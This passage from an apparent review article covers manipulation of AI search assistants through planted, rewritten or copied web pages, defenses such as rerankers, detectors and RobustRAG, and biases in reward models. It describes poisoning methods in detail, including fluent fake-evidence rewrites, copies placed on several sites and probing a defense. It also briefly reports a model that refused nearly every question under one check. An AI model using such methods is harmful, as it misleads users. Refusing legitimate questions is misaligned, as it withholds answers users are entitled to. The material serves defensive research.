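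All three agents used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and the simulation left out moderators who might delete a comment. Commercial agents may also differ a great deal. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either product because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web.

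### Why topics with few sources are easiest to capture

A *data void* is a subject on which the web has little reliable material. A page planted there is likely to reach the model because the search has few others to return. The model has learned little about the subject in training, and no other page in its context contradicts the planted page's claim. Nick Koudas, whose studies of citations and brands appear earlier, told the Wall Street Journal that an AI is like a human expert, who is harder to sway on a subject they know well.

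The type of question seems to matter as well as the subject. The web had no more information about the invented keyboard than about the engineering concept, yet far fewer assistants cited it. Later questions about the keyboard covered comparisons and whether to buy it, and there are many pages about other keyboards. That probably explains much of the difference, but Liu and colleagues changed the topic and the type of question together, so they could not isolate the cause.

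A planted comment needs a popular existing page to attach to, so it works best on a subject that many people discuss, whereas a new article works best on one that nobody has written about. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the agents found few user-written pages that recurred across questions about weight-loss and muscle supplements, and almost none of the planted text reached the agents. In a broader test with 460 questions about poorly studied supplements, the text reached the agent 21.5% of the time, and 10% of reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

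Influencing the answers to rare questions can still be worthwhile. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, Google has said it had never seen about 15% of 2025 searches before. Many of Bailyn's clients are obscure companies that make specialized products, such as industrial fittings. A fraudster can also benefit if just one victim looks up the fraudster's name.

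Publishing accurate information should help fill a void, but assistants don't always use it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity published articles on those claims.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but has very few human readers, so some researchers suspect it is meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

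Later studies explained such results differently. In August 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers. They referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%, usually warning that the claim was disputed. These references appeared mainly where reputable outlets had written little, so the researchers attributed them to data voids. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found in October 2025 that about 18% of answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-linked sources, and also attributed this to data voids.

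The three figures measure different things. NewsGuard based its prompts on claims the network was already spreading, which makes voids more likely. Some of those prompts were leading or written as if by a propagandist. The Institute counted citations of Russian state media, whether or not the answer repeated a falsehood.

A data void also doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can look for voids and fill them. But the later studies make it less likely that the network has changed what chatbots say about the war in general. The counts don't show what effect the network's pages had. A removal test could show this for retrieved pages, but influence through training data is much harder to test from outside.

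### Investigating a suspicious answer

Suppose users complain that an assistant keeps recommending an obscure hot tub for back pain. The operator can investigate as follows.

1. **Save the evidence.** Keep the answer, search queries, retrieved pages and full context. Pages can disappear while their influence continues. When Liu and colleagues deleted their articles, Doubao went on citing some of them for at least four days.
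2. **Repeat the question.** Ask it about 20 times with fresh searches and several neutral wordings. Leave out any phrase that may come from the seller, since a question containing "highest-rated for sciatica" will naturally find pages written to match it.
3. **Trace the claim.** Find which retrieved pages make it, including those that the answer doesn't cite. In the newspaper attack on Copilot, most successful answers never mentioned the page that carried the instructions.
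4. **Remove the suspect page.** Replay the saved context with neutral text of the same length in its place.
5. **Check the page's history and author.** The operator's crawl records may show when the claim first appeared. Look at who runs the site and what else the account has posted. The accounts behind the $14 purchase had previously covered unrelated commercial subjects.
6. **Look for copies.** Search for the page's unusual phrases and figures, compare posting times, and check whether the sites have a common owner. Then repeat the removal test without any of the copies.

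Copies of a false claim can make it look well supported. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which the company Lasso Security planted a false medical claim on a recipe site and surrounded it with fake editorial articles. Llama 4 Maverick promoted the claim in 92% of runs, while Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted it.

In the hot-tub case, suppose the assistant recommends the tub first in 14 of 20 replays with all the pages in place. It does so in 13 after the operator removes the most prominent blog, and in 3 after the operator removes all six blogs that use the same phrase. An operator who removed only the most prominent blog would wrongly clear it of influencing the recommendation.

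### What counts as proof

These steps answer separate questions, and a finding on one doesn't settle the others.

| Finding | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The answer changes when the page is removed | The page influenced the answer, honestly or not |
| The answer repeats a marker that existed only on the planted pages | The text came from one of those pages or a copy |
| Reliable records contradict the claim | The claim is false |
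| A payment record, an admission or proof of who controls the accounts | Someone placed the text deliberately |
| New accounts, sudden changes of subject, near-identical posts within minutes | Only suspicion |

The $14 purchase meets the standard for proof because the researchers had the payment record, the addresses of the posts and markers that had appeared nowhere before. An operator investigating a stranger's page will rarely have all of these. In the hot-tub case, the replays prove that the six blogs changed the recommendation, but the operator would still need something like an invoice or an admission from the agency to prove that the blogs were part of a paid campaign.

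The suspicious signs in the last row can have innocent explanations. A press release can put the same wording on many sites within minutes, and a new company will usually have new accounts. Liu and colleagues advise against labeling a single page as paid GEO without outside evidence, and say that nobody yet knows how often relying on these signs would catch real campaigns or implicate honest publishers. An operator can use the signs to decide which pages to investigate first.

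## Defending the search and answer steps

An operator can investigate a few suspicious pages by hand, but an assistant may consult dozens of pages for one question, so most protection has to be automatic. Software can screen each page, the reranker can demote it, or the operator can change how the model uses what it reads. Retrieval already blocks most traditional spam. The manipulated pages that get through tend to be as fluent and relevant as legitimate ones, so every defense sometimes penalizes a legitimate page. Outsiders can also query the assistant to learn what a defense blocks, but most published tests use attacks that weren't designed to evade the defense being tested.

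### Word lists and perplexity

The cheapest filter is a list of promotional words and phrases, such as "best" or "top choice". Another cheap filter measures perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it:

perplexity = e^(−(the sum of the natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities) ÷ number of tokens)

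If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The filter was meant to catch attacks like Kumar and Lakkaraju's, in which software searches for a string of tokens that moves a product up the list.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 ways of editing a product or page description. They edited 729 descriptions one at a time and had a model rank each list in ten shuffled orders, before and after the edit:

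rank gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

Moving from last to first gives a gain of 1, and moving up one place in a list of ten gives 0.11. The researchers also had a second language model judge whether each description was written to influence a ranking rather than inform a buyer. The word list flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions, so they set the judge's threshold to flag 6% too. Whenever a filter flagged an edit, they restored the original text. The table shows the average gain that remained.

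| Edit | No filter | Word list | Judge | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string of tokens (StealthRank) | 0.031 | −0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trial and error against the ranking model | 0.179 | 0.098 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| The same, with a different model writing the text | 0.177 | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Several rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Statistics added | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
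| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

The word list and the judge caught different edits, so they worked better together. Only the optimized strings stood out by perplexity, which they raised to between 1.6 and 9 times its original level. These strings were also among the weakest attacks, although they might have done better if the attacker had known the ranking prompt. The fluent edits in the table made the text more predictable on average, so a perplexity filter would let most of them through.

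Together, the two filters flagged about 10% of honest descriptions. If the errors were independent, an answer based on ten honest pages would have a 65% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.9^10). The threshold also has to suit the catalog. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four collections, it flagged 43% in the fifth. Martinez warns that an overly strict filter may penalize small publishers for simply describing their products.

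The main ranking model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, a tactic that worked for Bagga and colleagues with their Amazon listings.

### Scoring persuasion

A judge can also look for specific sales techniques. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-4o mini score each listing from 0 to 1 on five of them: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads the reader toward a purchase. A score of 0.8 on any one is enough to flag a listing. The system then moves the listing to the bottom and records the reason, so the seller can appeal.

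The main test of SCI-Defense used CORE, the method of Jin and colleagues. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the CORE passages written as a shopper's reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. At a similar error rate, a perplexity filter caught only 3% and 5%, respectively.

A simple length limit did almost as well because CORE's passages were long. It caught 87% and 80%, with 1.1% false positives. Yu and colleagues therefore shortened the attacks to the length of an honest listing. The length limit stopped working, and SCI-Defense did little better, reducing the attacks' success rate from 17.5–19% to 15–19%. But the full-length attacks had succeeded 51% of the time, so an attacker who shortens them to avoid detection loses most of the benefit.

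Softer wording also got past SCI-Defense, which caught 26% of passages that gently combined several techniques, 2.7% of rewrites with added statistics and 2.1% of those with an authoritative tone. It caught under 1% of passages that listed every possible use for a product, and these still raised the product's rank in 17.5% of cases.

Even a 1.2% false positive rate is a problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of a store's 10,000 listings contain CORE passages. The judge would catch about 93 of them and flag about 119 honest listings, so most of the sellers it demoted would be innocent. Sending the flagged listings to a person for review would be safer.

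A store could instead have a model paraphrase every listing, or truncate each one to 500 characters. In a smaller test with 105 successful attacks, truncation and SCI-Defense each stopped 104, and paraphrasing stopped 98. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest listings out of the top three and truncation pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. These are percentages of all honest listings, only about a third of which could have started in the top three. Among that third, the percentages that lost their place were about three times as high.

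The results were different for Aggarwal's rewrites that invent evidence, add keywords or sound more certain. Of the 51 that reached the top three, paraphrasing stopped 35, truncation 30 and SCI-Defense 10. GPT-4o mini also wrote the attacks and ranked the listings, which may have made its own work easier to recognize. One of the researchers is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that uses the system.

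### Catching false claims in well-written pages

A persuasion score does not measure whether a page is true. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested whether defenses could stop misinformation without blocking honest optimization. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of five source pages in two ways. Both versions used GEO techniques, but one kept every fact and the other added a false claim supported by invented evidence. The researchers discarded rewrites that read unnaturally or strayed too far from the original, which left 247 of 1,000 questions.

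The pages went through a search and a reranker, and three open models wrote the answers. An answer scored 1 if it stated the false claim outright, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. The attack success rate is the average score.

| Defense | Attack success | Passages blocked, original pages | Passages blocked, one page distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | | |
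| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The two general safety filters reduced the success rate by at most 3.2 points, and Granite Guardian's 1.7-point reduction could be due to chance. These filters screen for harmful or prohibited content, which doesn't include false claims in ordinary articles.

A third defense, from Nvidia, has the answering model check whether the retrieved pages support its answer. This check can't catch a false claim that comes from those pages. One model refused almost every question, including 98.4% of those with original pages. With the other two models, the check cut the attack's success rate by about 5 points, but one of them refused more answers based on original pages (12) than on distorted ones (8).

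Zheng and colleagues also suggest that a safety filter can make matters worse by removing pages that contradict the false claim. With the Granite Guardian filter in place, Llama 4 Scout gave worse answers to 74 questions and better answers to 57. But the filter removed only about 17 of some 2,780 passages, so it can't have caused most of the 131 changes. Ordinary variation between runs is a more likely explanation.

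C-GEO Guard, the researchers' own detector, cut the success rate by 26.5 points. It is a small model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Training moved the embeddings of distorted passages closer together and away from those of faithful rewrites and ordinary text. The researchers then calculated an average embedding for each of eight manipulation techniques, such as fake citations. The detector blocks a passage if the similarity between its embedding and any of these averages is at least 0.90.

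The detector recognizes how the training attacks presented false claims, not whether a claim is false. When GPT-5.5 wrote attacks from independently written instructions, the detector cut their success from 50.6% to 34.4%, a relative reduction of 32% instead of 47%. Nobody tested attackers who knew about the detector, and a plainly stated falsehood might get past it. The detector also blocked about one harmless passage for every four questions, with almost no effect on accuracy.

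### Demoting rewritten pages

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, treat a rewrite as an attack even if it keeps the facts. Their system, GEO Defender, first trains the reranker to undo the rewrite's advantage:

1. Take a question with three pages: an original, its rewritten version, and another relevant page.
2. Start with an ordinary reranker. Keep it fixed and train a small add-on that adjusts its scores.
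3. Convert the scores into shares. A page's share is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the candidates.
4. For each page, calculate the adjustment, ln(new share ÷ old share). If a page's share falls from 30% to 10%, its adjustment is −1.1.
5. Train the add-on to give the original and the other relevant page higher adjustments than the rewrite. Penalize any difference between the two harmless pages' adjustments, so that the add-on doesn't promote one at the other's expense.

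Some rewrites still reach the answering model, so GEO Defender also gives that model written guidance. The model first answers practice questions, and a second model compares the successes with the failures. An answer fails if it uses the rewritten page or ignores too much harmless evidence. The second model then adds, refines, merges or removes rules in the guidance. These rules cover signs of manipulation, harmless pages that show similar signs, and how to keep enough sources. After several rounds, the guidance goes into the prompt for every question.

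Li and colleagues built the defense using only 36 examples from three rewriting systems. They tested it on 616 examples from those three systems and four others, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three open models writing the answers. The table gives averages over the five models. The last column compares how much the answers used harmless pages with how much they did when no page had been rewritten.

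| Defense | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The 94.12% figure combines different results across the five models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 used more harmless pages than they did without an attack, while the other three used about 87% as many.

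The reranker provides most of the protection. With GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut the use of rewritten pages from 45.45% to 10.06% and kept the use of harmless pages at 98.79%. Adding the guidance cut the use of rewritten pages to 5.03%, but it also lowered the use of harmless pages to 86.68%. An operator who worries about losing good sources might use only the reranker.

Four of the seven rewriting systems were new to GEO Defender, but none was designed to get past it. A seller could run a method like CORE against the defended assistant and keep whichever wording still ranks well. This would probably take more attempts than it would against an undefended assistant, but nobody has measured how many.

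### Which rewrites should count as attacks

C-GEO Guard and GEO Defender are designed to block different things. Suppose a camera maker rewrites a confusing page to make it clear without changing any facts. *Counter-GEO-Bench* would count blocking the new page as a false positive, while GEO Defender's tests would count it as a success. The 29.2% and 6.20% figures therefore don't show which defense is better.

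Demoting faithful rewrites may be justified, because wording alone can decide which of several otherwise identical products an assistant recommends. But clear writing also helps readers, and GEO Defender may overcorrect. Its tests count any use of a rewritten page as a successful attack, even though the original would have appeared in some answers too.

A page can also mislead without stating anything false. Wen, Liu and colleagues (*SafeGEO*, 2026) gave models 600 shopping requests and rewrote a seller's page for a product that suited the buyer poorly. Gemma 4 31B put the product in its top three 3.4% of the time when the rewrite was truthful and mentioned the product's main limitation, and 80.8% of the time when a question-and-answer version left the limitation out.

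Martinez proposes four conditions for a legitimate rewrite: it must keep the facts and their qualifications true, use evidence that readers can verify, give the model no commands, and disclose its commercial purpose while treating rivals fairly. The page that left out the limitation fails the first condition.

A sensible compromise is to block pages that invent evidence or hide important limitations, but merely remove the advantage of faithful rewrites. The operator could measure how often the assistant uses the original pages, then weaken the reranker's adjustment until the assistant uses the faithful rewrites about as often.

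### Comparing pages with one another

An unusual page among otherwise similar results may be a planted one. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, use this idea against retrieval poisoning. Their system fetches ten pages and connects each pair with a link of this strength:

link strength = similarity of the two pages − 0.4 × (first page's similarity to the question + second page's similarity to the question), or zero if the result is negative

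The strength of the link between two pages is their similarity to each other minus 0.4 times the sum of their similarities to the question. The subtraction penalizes pages that echo the question. Suppose two honest pages have a similarity of 0.82 to each other and 0.6 each to the question. Their link has a strength of 0.82 − 0.4 × 1.2, or 0.34. A planted page with a similarity of 0.35 to the honest pages and 0.9 to the question has no link to them, because 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.5 is negative. A calculation based on PageRank then scores the pages, and the model reads the top five.

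The GRADA defense cut the success rate of a false-answer attack from 55.7% to 3.0% on ordinary search questions, using GPT-3.5 and one planted page. Accuracy on harmless pages rose slightly, from 58.6% to 62.0%. But accuracy fell from 64.3% to 50.0% on questions that required facts from several documents, probably because the necessary pages covered different subjects. GRADA might also discard a genuine page that is the first to report something, such as a camera recall.

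GRADA takes only about 0.05 seconds per question, but it assumes that planted pages are a minority. Similar posts, like those Liu and colleagues bought for $14, would count in one another's favor in GRADA's calculation. An outsider could also copy material from honest pages to make planted pages look less unusual. Zheng and colleagues suggest merging near-identical pages first, which would help against exact copies but less against paraphrases.

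GRADA is also poorly suited to defending against preference exploitation, since a flattering camera review may closely resemble other camera reviews. Measuring similarity between listings didn't help SCI-Defense either. Its designers removed the measure because detection rates were only 81% and 71% with it, compared with 90% and 96% without it.

### Answering from separate groups of pages

An operator can limit a persuasive page's influence by having the model read the retrieved pages in separate groups. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which does this. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) The model writes an answer from each group, and software counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the common ones. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords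 without seeing the pages again. Another version instead combines the model's next-token predictions from each group.

Suppose a system puts each of ten pages in its own group and uses each group to answer which mountain is the highest. Eight answers name Everest, one names Fuji and one is unusable. If the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least three answers, it drops Fuji. Making the Fuji page more persuasive would not change this, because the page can affect only one answer.

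This is the only defense here with a guarantee against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. For 38% of questions in one test set, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. The tests mostly let the attacker write one page in ten. Without an attack, accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. The defense cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used GPT-3.5 and two small open models.

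The loss of accuracy varies. When Zheng and colleagues tested the keyword version alongside GRADA, GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmless pages fell from 76% to 59% on one set of questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 57% to 34% on another. The defense also took 11.6 seconds per question, because the model has to answer several times.

An outsider could defeat the guarantee by publishing more pages than it allows. An operator could group six blogs belonging to one agency's clients so that they count only once, but would first have to discover the connection.

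Voting also suits factual questions better than recommendations. If ten makers' pages each recommend their own camera, every camera gets one vote. The assistant could instead use separate groups to check individual facts, such as whether a camera is waterproof, and then compare the cameras in the usual way.

### Warnings and checks in the prompt

Changing the prompt is easy, but general warnings offer limited protection. Wen and colleagues tested five kinds of instruction against eight realistic rewrites of a seller's page. The table shows how often a product that was a poor fit for the buyer reached the top three.

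| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful rewrite | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Manipulated page, no defense | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ignore commands in the sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Give reasons and cite sources | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Compare claims across all sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Require clear support for claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
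| List the evidence for and against before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

Telling the model to ignore commands hardly helps when most of the pages contain no commands. Asking it to explain its choices can even backfire, because it may cite the misleading page. With Gemma, a measure of ranking quality fell from 68.6 to 39.9.

The most effective instruction makes the model write down supporting and conflicting evidence for each product before ranking them. This seems to address the cause of many bad recommendations, which is that the model overlooks a product's main flaw. When Gemma's answer overlooked the flaw, the product reached the top three 92.8% of the time, compared with 58.6% when the answer recognized it. The instruction makes answers longer, and it slightly lowered the quality of Devstral's ranking. Even with the instruction, the manipulated pages did far better than truthful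 ones.

The other sources in this test were all truthful, so the model could find evidence against the claim. If a seller repeated the claim on several other sites, or chose an obscure product that nobody else has reviewed, the model might find little such evidence.

### Choosing defenses

An operator can choose among these defenses based on their cost and how much harm to honest pages it will accept. The error figures come from different tests, so they allow only a rough comparison.

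| Defense | Added cost | Measured harm to honest content | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Almost none | Flags 6% of descriptions | Choosing pages to review |
| C-GEO Guard | Very small | Blocks 2.3% of passages | Invented evidence |
| GEO Defender's reranker | Some training | Little loss of harmless pages, but demotes faithful rewrites | Open web search |
| GRADA | 0.05 seconds | Up to 14 points of accuracy | Document collections with few planted pages |
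| SCI-Defense | One model call per listing | Flags 1.2% of listings | Stores that can review appeals |
| Evidence check | A longer answer | Small loss of quality with one of three models | Expensive purchases |
| RobustRAG | Several answers per question | Up to 23 points of accuracy | Important factual questions |

For an operator on a small budget, the trained reranker is the best starting point for web search. Word lists, perplexity filters and C-GEO Guard work without the user's question, so the operator can run them once, when the crawler collects a page. With more money, the operator can add the evidence check for recommendations and use RobustRAG only for questions where a false answer could do serious harm. A company that controls its own model could also retrain it.

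What a filter may do on its own depends on how many false positives the operator will tolerate. If the operator will accept losing one honest page in every 50 answers, and each answer draws on ten pages, the filter can wrongly block at most 1 page in 500, or 0.2%. Neither C-GEO Guard nor SCI-Defense met that standard in the main tests, so both should only lower a page's rank slightly or send it to a reviewer. A store that can quickly reverse a wrongful demotion can use a stricter filter.

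Before relying on any of these defenses, the operator should have testers attack the complete system. The testers should get as many attempts as a determined seller could make, and should be able to see the assistant's answer after each one and use it to revise their pages. The operator should then test the best rewrites on new questions, along with honest pages that have been edited as much.

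## Correcting the preferences in training

Filters and rerankers don't change the answering model's preferences, so a page that gets through is as persuasive to the model as before. A company that trains its own model can try to change those preferences, but it first has to know which stage of training produced them, and the evidence on that is uneven.

### Where the preferences come from

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. Famous brands and publishers appear in those documents far more often than obscure ones, which probably explains why models favor familiar brands. The name-swapping experiments showed that names change a model's choices, but they did not vary the pretraining data, so this explanation is still an inference.

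Developers then tune the model on ratings of its answers. Since people can't rate millions of answers, developers train a *reward model* to predict the ratings:

1. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the chance of people preferring answer A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
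3. The assistant's model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step can turn a slight bias into a strong habit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where such training ends up:

chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × e^(score ÷ β)

Here β sets how closely training keeps the model to its original behavior. Suppose two answers with the same content start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the one with a bulleted list 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, the list version becomes e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the model chooses it over the other 88% of the time. Real training may stop before the difference gets this large.

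The bias seems to start in the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters picked it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on this data relied on such features more than people did. In a separate set of matched answers, five style features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

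There is also direct evidence that a reward model can pass its bias on to the models it trains. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with an ordinary reward model. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words in one model and from 301 to 318 in the other, while answer quality rose only slightly.

But a reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the model trained with it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that all five reward models they tested favored answers without hedging. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of them, the Llama model's stated confidence didn't change.

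Reward models score the answers a model writes, so their preferences may not carry over to the web pages it relies on. An assistant that has learned to write confident lists might also favor pages written that way, or such pages might just be easier for it to reuse, but none of these reward-model studies tested either idea. The aspartame experiment is evidence against a simple carry-over, since a confident tone and scientific references did not help a page win there.

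Retrievers acquire their preferences differently. A neural retriever trains on questions paired with passages that answer them, and learns to give each pair similar embeddings. If the pairs reward only relevance, this training does not teach the retriever to recognize whether a passage is true or who wrote it. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same topic may have similar embeddings, so a retriever that relies only on similarity cannot tell them apart. This kind of training should also favor pages that repeat the question, although this is inferred from the method, not measured.

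### What reward models and judges favor

Developers also use ordinary language models as judges, to grade assistants and to produce ratings for training. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three judges on five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so any general effect of rewriting would cancel out. Three people judged each pair.

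The models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time on lists. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but so did most people. The judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) makes a stronger case against formatting. Five judges compared versions of the same answer in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. They also compared short answers with padded versions almost three times as long. The table shows the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the plain or shorter one.

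| Judge | Markdown | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, and its result conflicts with the strong preference for lists among Bharadwaj's raters, so it isn't clear how much of the model judges' preference is a mistake. All five model judges are well behind current models.

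Some attempts to remove reward models' bias toward long answers can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The right answers were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

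*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of bias, including a preference for answers that cite an authority, whether or not the answers are correct. Zhou and colleagues count a bias only where the judge had chosen correctly before they added the irrelevant feature, to separate bias from ignorance. The five reward models in the BiasReducer study picked the better answer in 67.0% of the benchmark's pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure covers the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show how much invented references contributed to it.

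### Counterexample pairs

If the training data link style with quality, developers can add counterexamples. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, kept the other answer as the winner, and trained the reward models further on these pairs.

The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely, since the response with the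 added feature is always the rejected one, which teaches a model to penalize jargon, for example, when the aim is for jargon not to affect its scores.

Pairs labeled as ties avoid this problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of example. In the first, a language model makes an answer better or worse in one respect that matters, such as accuracy, and the better version wins. In the second, two answers are attached to a question unrelated to either. Both are useless there, so the reward model should score them equally whatever their style. Nobody has to list the misleading features in advance, which would help against outsiders who keep finding new ones.

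With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, average accuracy on RewardBench reached 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier debiasing method. The largest gain was on safety questions, from 74.7% to 87.1%. In a second version of the reward model, which scores each answer separately, accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

Neither team tested web answers. The closest equivalent is the training of GEO Defender's reranker. A developer could extend the idea to the answering model by training it on pairs of pages. Some pairs would contain a plain page and one that has the same facts but repeats the question, and the developer would label these a tie. Other pairs would contain a plain true page and a polished false one, and the developer would label the true page the winner.

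### Taking style out of the score

Developers can also correct the score directly, most simply by subtracting a penalty for every word. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training the small Llama model, and its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens as intended. But its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less reliable as a predictor of whether an answer was right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these problems. One likely reason for them is that hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty also discourages expressing doubt.

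Fein and colleagues remove a feature from inside the reward model instead. They average the model's internal activations over padded answers, do the same for concise ones, and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction, *p*, that represents padding. They then remove that direction from the activations, *h*, of every answer before the model scores it:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

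Removing the preference for length this way cut average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the general test, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the penalty on hedging did not lower average accuracy. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, their accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed on flattery because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

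BiasReducer edits only the reward model's last layer, which turns the activations into a score. It prepares one edit for each feature. For a new set of answers, it applies up to four edits, for the features that most affect the scores there. Average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. The 18-point gain, on pairs chosen so that style conflicted with people's preferences, brought accuracy to only 50.8%, about the same as guessing. Two small models trained with an edited reward model wrote 285 and 291 words on average, instead of 331 and 318, with similar or better quality. These tests, like those of Fein and Lamparth, did not involve web pages.

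Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction may move a bias without removing it. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule this out. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule it out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the result depends on which model the developer then trains. They propose training a model with the corrected scores, or at least using the scores to select among its answers, and then measuring the features the correction was not meant to change. They recommend tracking length, confidence and flattery along with correctness, using at least two different starting models. Liu and colleagues nearly meet this standard with BiasReducer, but their main results leave out confidence.

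### Training a model to weigh sources

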